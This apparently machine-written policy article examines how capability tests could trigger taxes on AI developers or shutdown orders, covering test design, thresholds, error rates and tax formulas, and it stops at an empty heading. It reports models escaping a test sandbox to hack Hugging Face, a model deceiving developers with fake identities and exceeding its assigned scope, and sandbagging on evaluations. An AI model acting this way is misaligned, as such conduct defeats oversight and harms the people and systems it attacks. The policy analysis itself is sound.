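# Taxing AI developers or shutting down models in response to capability tests

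## What capability tests are and what governments could do with the results

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build them to write, program, do research and act on a user's behalf, but the same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Developers and government institutes therefore run capability tests (also called capability evaluations), which are structured trials of what a model can do, especially anything dangerous. In response to a bad result, a government could charge the developer a test-linked tax, which rises with the measured danger, or issue a shut-down order, a binding instruction to stop offering or running the model.

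Some governments already have the power to shut down models, and legislators elsewhere are considering such powers. In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's Claude models offline. Taxes linked to capability tests exist mainly as proposals and economic theory.

### What a test looks like

Testers in biology test models on the steps that lead up to a weapon, because asking volunteers to build one would be irresponsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, describes such tests in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices with a task. It also tested how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen and how accurately it answered LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

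Testers then compare the results with a threshold that the developer wrote down beforehand. At OpenAI, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives people with basic training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model that recites a textbook adds little counterfactual assistance, because people could already read the textbook. OpenAI makes the comparison with the tools available in 2021, so a new model can reach the threshold even if rival models already give the same help. The next level, "Critical", covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole engineering process on its own once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

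Computer security capabilities can be tested more directly, by letting a model attack a real program on an isolated machine. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score might only mean that the answers had leaked into the training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Human experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser. It built a chain of attacks that let it run commands on the host computer after the browser opened a web file.

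OpenAI concluded from this that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model to do so. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

Developers do much of the capability testing themselves. Private evaluators also test frontier models, as do two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, has sections on outside tests by the UK institute and by Apollo Research, a private evaluator. In November 2026 OpenAI began placing outside assessors on its premises, and *Our first phase of embedded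 assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, argued that better evaluations of AI systems will make it easier for officials of every kind to enforce the law. The tests sometimes give wrong results, in some cases because a model can underperform on purpose.

### Ability, conduct and safeguards

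Safety tests of AI models measure three different things: what a model can do, what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave, and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. People often call all of these "capability tests", but legislators benefit from using the term more strictly, because a model can do badly on one kind of test and well on another, as Astra did.

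Astra's ability to attack computer systems was the highest OpenAI had recorded, but it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's tests of conduct. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then built a test that gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and checked whether they would attack decoys in the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra also drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks.

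The UK institute's tests of the same model were less reassuring. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in the institute's simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which might excuse some of this, but Robert Kirk of the institute pointed out that it also attacked targets it had described as real. Both findings can be true, because a conduct score covers only the situations the testers thought of, and OpenAI modeled its decoys on one incident while the institute staged different situations.

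Safeguards are meant to stop users from reaching a model's dangerous abilities. Testers usually check them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's protections. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also runs separate filters and monitoring to catch requests that the model doesn't refuse.

A developer's options after a bad result depend on which of these measures a law or policy uses as its trigger, the finding that sets off a tax, a restriction or a shut-down. If the trigger is ability alone, the developer can avoid it only by making a weaker product, whereas failed safeguards can be repaired. OpenAI spent several weeks of the summer repairing safeguards, while Astra's ability to attack did not change.

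### The range of responses

The idea that a test result should decide a model's fate is older than most of the tests. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed that risk assessments determine whether and how a developer releases a model, with outcomes that run from no restriction to no release at all. The authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they doubted that self-regulation would be enough. They discussed a supervisory authority that could punish violations, and licences for releasing and perhaps for developing frontier models. With the options that others have added since, the range looks like this, from mildest to most severe:

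| Response | What the developer must do | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Disclose its safety policy or test results | California's SB 53, for large developers |
| Required safeguards | Add protections against the measured danger | OpenAI's own rule for models at its High level |
| Fine | Pay for having broken a rule | Penalties of the kind Anderljung and colleagues discussed |
| Tax | Pay according to the danger, and carry on | Proposals only |
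| Restricted access | Offer the dangerous functions to selected users | Astra's advanced cyber functions |
| Blocked release | Keep a finished model from the public | GPT-6.1 Astra, by the company's own choice |
| Withdrawal | Take down a model already on offer | Two Claude models, June 2026 |
| Halt to training | Stop developing the model | OpenAI's two-week pause in summer 2026 |

The order is rough, because a tax can be high enough to work as a ban, and a two-day withdrawal may cost less than a large fine. In many of the examples, companies are restraining themselves. OpenAI, for instance, was applying its own policy when it limited Astra's strongest security functions to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

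A halt to training is the most far-reaching response because it applies before there is any product. The Hugging Face incident is a reason to consider acting that early. The harm came from models still in internal testing, so no ban on sales would have prevented it. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting one of the biggest on August 28. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

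Three of the payments a government could require are fines, taxes and regulatory fees, which differ in why the developer owes the money. A fine punishes a developer for doing something the law forbids. A tax applies to something the law allows, so a developer that pays it has done nothing wrong and may continue. A regulatory fee covers the cost of oversight, such as the hours officials spend examining a model, so its size depends on the regulator's expenses rather than the danger the model poses.

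The case for a tax rests on externalities, which are costs that an activity imposes on outsiders and that its price leaves out. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer still collects its subscription fee, while the hospital and its patients bear the loss. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that innovation without guardrails could impose "excessive negative externalities on society". Economists' standard remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which equals the externality. If a model could be expected to cost outsiders $50 million a year, its developer would owe that amount in tax, and would either make the model less dangerous or keep offering it only if it was worth more than the tax. The main difficulty is converting a test score into an estimate of harm in dollars.

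Whether a shut-down order works depends on who holds the model. A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, and users reach it over the internet, so the provider can cut off access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can keep and run a copy. An order to the developer does not stop people from running copies they have already downloaded.

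### Companies' promises to pause

Companies took up the idea of acting on test results before governments did. In 2023, METR introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy, in which a developer names dangerous abilities in advance, tests for them, and commits to a response if a model has them. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined them later.

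Twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety policy by December 2025. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine of them set out conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Only six did both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere did neither. All twelve also provided for revising their policies, so a company can rewrite a commitment it finds inconvenient.

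A company generally promises only to stop if a model crosses a threshold before adequate safeguards are in place, and it may resume once they are. Astra went through this whole sequence in a month. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities and slowed development, as its policy required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported the slowdown. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating and judged the new safeguards sufficient, and two days later it released the model. OpenAI made all of these judgments internally. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

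Some of this has since become law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Jain described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). These were results of alignment tests, which examine how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers and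 users want.

Jain described a trade-off in which a model that gives up at the first obstacle is lazy, but one trained to push through obstacles may also push through those that people put there on purpose. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) quotes a statement in which Jain said the new version improved on its predecessor in some areas but fell short on "scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. OpenAI intends to build later versions on the same base model.

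The finding was more about behavior than capability. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra to the public that same month with a Critical rating for its hacking ability, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. A law triggered by capability alone would have applied to the model OpenAI released, and would have given regulators no obvious reason to treat its successor differently.

No government ordered the delay. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. Companies can make money by having the best model on the market, some users promised to switch to Anthropic because of the delay, and companies further behind have even more reason to rush. Kate Devlin of King's College London similarly said that technology companies, not regulators, still decide what is safe. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who wants a pause in AI development,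 welcomed the decision but was not much reassured, because he thinks nobody understands these systems well enough to build them safely.

The decision is some evidence against the most cynical view of company policies. OpenAI gave up a planned launch just before its annual developer conference, when, as Jackson notes, talk of safety problems was already unsettling investors. But one act of restraint by one company is weak evidence of what its competitors would do, or what OpenAI would do next time. A government that wanted to make the decision itself would need OpenAI's test results and a written standard for judging them.

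## How a test result becomes a legal trigger, and how often it would be wrong

Turning a model's score into a finding that a government can act on takes several steps. Testers choose the tasks, get the best performance they can from the model, and compare the result with a threshold. Someone then has to infer how much real-world risk the result implies and decide what to do about it. Companies already follow these steps under their own policies, and their experience shows where mistakes occur.

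### From a score to a finding

The choice of tasks limits what a score can show. One common biology test, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers factual knowledge and short tasks that a model can do on a computer. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety tests on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's score as 0.574, equal to or slightly above the scores of earlier models. An official couldn't tell from that score alone whether the model could help someone make a virus.

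A low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. For example, a model often does better on a hard task with more computing time. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside commentary on another Anthropic model, raises this worry about a test of designing RNA sequences. Anthropic allowed the model a million tokens (the small units of text that models process), which cost about $50. The human participants had two to three hours, and the reviewers estimated that comparable scientists are paid $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the humans had between two and ten times the model's resources, and that the model might have scored higher with an equal budget.

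Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold in biology depends heavily on judgment. Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, CB-2, covers a model that could replace the very specialized expertise a well-resourced team needs to design and deploy a novel weapon. In November 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence from an exercise in which teams wrote research reports with the model's help. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how novel its ideas were. But graders thought that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. The model might therefore have triggered a law based on time saved, but would not have triggered one based on feasible plans.

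Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it, and doubts that the method would predict a sudden jump in ability. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 similarly accepted that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but noted that the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside check. A company can rely on this kind of expert judgment to apply its own policy, but a tax authority would have more trouble because the developer could reasonably ask which number its model had exceeded.

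A clear test result does not settle what should be done about it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High capability in both cybersecurity and biology, and OpenAI released them with extra safeguards. A legislature could respond to the same finding with a tax or a ban.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

OpenAI's High and Critical levels are capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do. A risk threshold is defined by how likely and how severe a harm can be before it is unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

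Other industries use numerical risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Capability is easier to measure than risk because testers can watch a model attempt a task. To estimate risk, they would also need to know how many people want to do harm, how far those people would get without the model, whether the safeguards would stop them, and how much damage would follow. Most of these factors have little to do with the model, so capability is only a proxy for risk. For example, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same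 underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. A capability threshold would treat them identically, while a risk threshold would require someone to work out whether a model with strong safeguards that anyone can use is more dangerous than a less guarded one that few can use.

Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. They thought that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to settle decisions directly, and that regulators ultimately had the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. They also discussed a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more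 than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Officials can check this early and easily, but it is a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer examination.

Practice has since moved some way toward estimating risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in terms of expected harm in its section on misalignment (cases where a model's aims differ from what its developer intended). It concludes, for example, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, but it argues this in words and doesn't give the kind of probabilities aviation regulators use. The report also records that Anthropic changed its own threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company can do that between reports, whereas a threshold in a statute would stay the same until legislators amended it.

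### How well tests predict harm

The best public evidence on the gap between test scores and real harm in biology is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together modeled how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials they needed.

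Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Frontier models were already outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, so an official relying on those scores would have expected the models to make a clear difference. Chat logs suggest one reason they didn't. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for cloning. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

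The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the data are compatible with the AI group's success rate being anything from a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the AI group did about 1.4 times as well on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but only weak evidence about whether there was a modest one.

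It is also weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known weapons. A new trial could test that judgment, but the last one took eight weeks in the laboratory, and its results came out almost six months later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after confirming its cyber rating. A regulator that insisted on evidence as good as a trial's would often be ruling on a model its developer had already replaced.

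Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that safety tests work in other industries because a causal theory connects the test to later use. For example, a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at 30, because a slower crash involves less force. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI models. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a talking toy that passes a safety test by refusing every dangerous request, but only because those requests all happen to contain the word "help". The toy would still give bomb-making instructions to a child who asked for them without using that word.

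This is a strong argument against certifying a model as safe because it passed a test, but it is weaker when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability. Astra's testers didn't need a theory of neural networks to see that it had broken into a hardened browser, though they would need more evidence to estimate how much harm would result. Test results are therefore better evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

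### Tests that lose their value

Even a good test can stop working. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard measure of how well models write software. It contains 500 real programming problems, and for each one a model has to fix a bug without seeing the tests that will check its work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. Of these, 59.4% (about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole set) had serious faults, and many had tests that rejected correct answers. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could also reproduce some problems or their official solutions from memory, because the material was public and had ended up in the training data.

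A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look weaker than it is, while memorized solutions make it look stronger. If the test covered weapons instead of programming, the same faults would hide some dangerous models and flag some harmless ones.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The next day an outside programmer published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 of the test's problems. The most common fault was that a problem's checks barely tested whether the program did what it should. More than four months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. By then the best scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If a law had used either test as its trigger, officials would have had to defend findings based on a test that its own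 sponsor had abandoned.

A model's score can also change because the test changes, even when the model stays the same. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026 after finding that some models had copied answers from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that switching to a new test raised one OpenAI system's score on the firm's index from 65 to 76. That switch would have pushed the system over a legal threshold of 70.

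Models sometimes recognize a test and behave differently in it. They may also deliberately do worse than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk assessment that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that they may have stronger hidden abilities. METR warned that its early tests of OpenAI's o3 model were "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, argues that METR could not have detected sandbagging without access to the model's internal reasoning. Sandbagging makes low scores less trustworthy than high ones, because a model can hide an ability much more easily than it can fake one.

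### How often a flag would be wrong

Nobody knows the error rates of current tests for dangerous abilities, but an invented example shows why they matter. Suppose regulators test 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 4 of the 5 dangerous models and 9.5 of the 95 harmless ones. Only about 30% of the 13.5 flagged models are dangerous, even though the test classifies most models correctly. The false flags outnumber the true ones because there are so many more harmless models than dangerous ones.

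Regulators could require a second, independent test with the same error rates. The table compares three rules they might use.

| Rule for flagging a model | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive on a single test | 4 | 9.5 | 1 | 30% |
| Positive on both of two tests | 3.2 | about 1 | 1.8 | 77% |
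| Positive on at least one of two tests | 4.8 | about 18 | 0.2 | 21% |

Requiring two positive results removes almost all the false flags, but regulators miss nearly twice as many dangerous models. Accepting either positive result catches more dangerous models but produces more false flags. In this example, no way of combining the tests reduces both errors, so regulators would need a better test to do that.

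The figures also depend on how common dangerous models are. If 20 of the 100 models were dangerous, the single test would correctly flag 16 and wrongly flag 8, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct. A test could therefore become more reliable as a trigger only because more models had become dangerous.

The benefit of a second test depends on how independent its errors are from those of the first. Two sets of virology questions drawn from the same textbooks would probably produce the same errors, and a model that deliberately underperformed on one would likely do so on the other. A question set followed by a laboratory trial would be a better pair, but much slower.

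For a tax, missing a dangerous model is the more serious error. A tax authority can refund a developer it charged by mistake, but the developer of a dangerous model that the test misses pays nothing and has no new reason to make it safer. For most dangers, a false alarm is worse when the penalty is a shutdown, because all the model's customers lose a useful product and nobody can give them back the work they lost. With the single test, officials would shut down about 2.4 harmless models for every dangerous one. That might still be worthwhile if the danger were a pandemic, because missing a dangerous model would then be the worse error.

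Officials could reduce the conflict by acting in stages. In the example, they might briefly suspend the 13.5 models that test positive once, then withdraw the 4 or so that test positive again. The other 9 or so would return to the market, including an average of 0.8 dangerous models that the second test missed.

### What a developer gains by avoiding a bad result

All these figures assume that the developer wants the test to work. At present, a company that reports a dangerous ability usually has to add safeguards and accept some delay. If the same report brought a large tax or the loss of the market, the company would have a reason not to make it. Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds could similarly encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates.

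A developer's easiest way to get a favorable result is to test less. It could give the model a smaller computing budget, hire fewer experts, or stop when the first attempts failed, all without writing anything false. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 didn't accuse Anthropic of doing this, but they couldn't tell from the published information whether the computing budget for the tests was high enough.

A developer could also train a model to fail the known test questions while keeping the underlying ability. This can be hard to distinguish from real safety work, since removing a dangerous skill also lowers test scores. SWE-bench Verified lost its value without any such plan, because its answers were in public material that many developers use for training.

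The most obvious remedy is compulsory testing by outsiders. In March 2026 the European Commission published draft rules for its own evaluations under the AI Act. Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, says the draft would give evaluators access to a model's trained parameters, the computers it runs on, and anything else the provider's employees can see. Uuk wants the Commission to test models both with and without their safeguards, because testing only the finished product could miss abilities that the safeguards hide.

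Outside testers also need to be independent. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems in American industries and found that public bodies do more of the work themselves where the potential harm to outsiders is high and the information is sensitive, as in aviation. They recommend that governments take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, since private auditors do worse work when they have conflicts of interest. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. Because such staff are scarce, Uuk would let evaluators come straight from AI companies until August 2028. Compulsory outside testing is the strongest of the remedies, but for some years many testers may be former colleagues of the people whose models they test.

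Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train a model to the test. After its experience with SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI called for more privately written tests, though it acknowledged that they take a lot of resources. Questions are hard to keep secret when the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can record every question that arrives. The European draft would let the Commission order a provider to switch off such logging. Secrecy is also less fair to a developer facing a shut-down order, which will want to see the questions that led to it.

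The penalty needed to deter concealment depends on how often regulators would discover it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an honest report costs a developer $50 million in tax, and that a developer that hides the result has a one-in-five chance of being caught and paying the tax plus a penalty. Reporting honestly is cheaper on average only if the penalty exceeds $200 million. If regulators discovered four concealed results in five, a penalty above $12.5 million would be enough. Better outside testing therefore allows much smaller fines. Where an honest report would make the developer lose its whole product, the penalty would have to be far larger.

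A safe harbor encourages honesty by protecting developers from punishment for problems they report promptly, rather than by punishing concealment more heavily. It can reasonably cover fines for past lapses. But if it also cancels the tax or the shut-down order, a dangerous model stays on the market at no extra cost to its developer. A partial version, such as a lower tax rate for results that the developer volunteers, would keep some of the incentive to report and some of the tax's intended effect. Neither version helps when a developer never ran the test and has nothing to disclose, so a law with a safe harbor would still need to set a minimum amount of testing.

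## Ways to tax developers according to how dangerous their models test

A test-linked tax would charge developers more for models that test as more dangerous, and leave them to decide how to respond. The economist Arthur Pigou set out the reasoning in 1920. One of his examples was factory smoke, and governments now tax carbon emissions for the same reason. Applying the idea to AI is harder because the worst harms from AI models haven't happened yet, so inspectors can't measure them as they can measure smoke leaving a chimney.

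### The Pigouvian argument

A developer that ignores externalities when deciding what to release will release some models that do society more harm than good. It will also spend too little on safeguards, since it pays for all of them while other people get most of the benefit.

A tax equal to the expected harm makes the developer pay for harm that would otherwise be left out of its costs. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes three ways a company can respond to such a tax: do less of the taxed activity, switch to something less harmful, or pass the cost on to customers. Higher prices can also reduce the harm, because customers then buy less.

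Suppose, with invented figures, that a test implies that a model adds a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $100 billion. A tax equal to the expected harm would be $100 billion divided by 10,000, or $10 million a year. If the estimated chance were ten times higher, the tax would be $100 million a year. The developer can then compare the price of a safeguard with the tax it saves. At the lower estimate, a filter that halves the chance of disaster saves $5 million a year, so it is worth buying at $4 million a year but not at $6 million. At the higher estimate, it saves $50 million a year and is worth buying at either price.

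The main advantage of a tax over a detailed rule is that officials don't need to know which safeguards are cheapest. Developers know more about that than officials do, and a tax gives them a reason to find out. But this works only if adding a safeguard, such as a filter, lowers the tax, so the tax would have to depend partly on tests with the safeguards switched on, not only on the model's raw ability.

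### What to tax and where the test result enters

Faivre and Cen give three purposes for taxing AI: correcting harmful conduct, paying for oversight, and redistributing the gains. What the government should tax depends on the purpose. A corrective tax has to apply to something the developer can reduce, as close to the harm as possible. A tax that pays for oversight only has to apply to the companies that create the need for it. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 fiscal year, so the lower tax in the example would be enough to double that funding, if the law reserved the money for testing. A redistributive tax can be based on profits, in which case a developer would owe nothing for a dangerous model that made no money.

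Legislators could apply a corrective tax to training a model, releasing it or using it. Faivre and Cen favor taxing use when harm grows with use, as it does with electricity, and taxing earlier when the harm is hard to reverse, as with the unrestricted availability of frontier models without guardrails. Legislators also have to decide who pays, which is difficult when one company trains a model and another adapts it. If the adaptation brings out a dangerous skill, charging the original developer seems unfair, but taxing every kind of training would also discourage useful adaptations.

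The tax rate should match the extra harm, which requires estimating both the probability of a disaster and its cost. Faivre and Cen describe the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe as inherently speculative. They point out that a government can deliberately set a low rate and still collect revenue, although a low rate also gives developers less reason to make models safer.

A test result can set the tax rate, trigger the tax at a threshold, or qualify the developer for a tax credit. The table compares the three using an invented danger score from 0 to 100.

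| Where the result enters | Score of 30 | Score of 69 | Score of 71 | No valid test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate: $1 million per point | $30 million | $69 million | $71 million | Unknown |
| Threshold: $60 million at 70 or above | Nothing | Nothing | $60 million | Nothing |
| Credit: everyone owes $60 million, less $50 million for a score below 70 | $10 million | $10 million | $60 million | $60 million |

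The rate follows measured danger most closely, but a one-point difference in score changes the tax, and few tests are that precise. The threshold works with a less precise test, since officials only need to know which side of the line a model is on. However, a developer whose model scores 71 can save $60 million by lowering its score by two points, even if the model becomes no safer.

The credit creates almost the same cliff but puts the burden of proof on the developer. A developer that never runs the test pays the full tax, which removes the temptation to test less. But the credit rewards low scores, which are less trustworthy than high ones. Faivre and Cen discuss a version in which companies pay less if their systems do well on safety benchmarks. They think it could be more precise than a general profits tax but fragile, because a company might pass the test without reducing the risk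 much.

### Taxing the training run

Several proposals tax models by size, which avoids the problem of measuring how dangerous they are. In 2023 Sammet and Wale published a formula for taxing training runs on the Effective Altruism Forum. The tax depends on the model's number of parameters and the amount and type of training data, and small models are exempt. In the simplest version, doubling either the parameters or the data doubles the tax.

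To illustrate the formula, Sammet and Wale chose a rate that would put a $1 billion tax on a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 45 terabytes of text. That was about 200 times what they thought the training run had cost. At the same rate, the tax on a model with a thousandth of the parameters and a thousandth of the data would be $1,000. They chose a high rate because they wanted to slow progress toward artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can) without burdening developers of, say, a small model that detects skin cancer.

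In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, Mowshowitz also prefers taxing training to taxing use, partly because an equal tax on every request would encourage developers to build more dangerous models. Customers would get better value from one request to a very powerful model than from many requests to a small one. Training runs are also easier to find than individual uses, and officials could ask whether the developer of any model on the market had paid the tax.

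The two proposals differ on how steeply the tax should rise. Mowshowitz wants it to rise faster than the size of the training run, so that it falls mainly on the largest models. Sammet and Wale considered a steep curve but preferred a tax proportional to size, because nobody knows how big a model has to be before it is dangerous. If someone got the same abilities from a model half the size, the proportional tax would halve, while a very steep one might shrink by a factor of a million and stop almost nobody. That is a good reason to prefer the proportional tax, but also a reason to doubt size as a measure, since either tax would fall while the danger stayed the same.

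Neither tax depends on a capability test. Both would treat Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 identically despite their different safeguards, so neither would give Anthropic a reason to add safeguards.

A reader replying to Sammet and Wale questioned the comparison with carbon taxes. A thousand drivers do about a thousand times as much harm as one, so it makes sense to charge each the same amount per liter of fuel. With AI, the first company to build a more powerful model creates much of the new risk, and those that follow add less. The reader suggested taxing models by how far they are ahead of a moving threshold, but thought a permit would be simpler because no more than about 20 companies matter. A tax linked to capability tests could also charge only for danger beyond what existing models pose, but that would give each developer a reason to let a rival go first.

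### Fees based on estimates of risk

The published design closest to a tax on danger is a kind of compulsory insurance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers of the largest models pay the government a fee for each training run, and that the government cover the damage if there is a disaster. Trout describes this as "from another angle, a Pigouvian tax". The US government has a similar arrangement for nuclear power, but it charged each plant fixed rates based on its maximum power output, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more carefully.

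Trout would base the fee on risk instead. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts would be surveyed regularly, perhaps once a year, on how likely those disasters are. Some of the best-informed experts work for the developers, who would pay lower fees if everyone underestimated the risk. Trout therefore suggests paying experts according to a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts the others' answers, and earns more if their own estimate turns out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts earn the most by being honest if most of the others are honest too. Developers would still have a motive to lie, so the agency could pay much more for answers that score well, or ignore a developer's estimate when setting that developer's fee.

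Test results would affect this fee only through the experts' judgment. This is partly an advantage, because an expert, unlike a formula, can discount a test whose answers have leaked. But the survey would fix the fee scale for the whole period before developers had trained many of the models it applied to, so a bad result for a model would come too late to change the fee for training it.

### Credits for safety work

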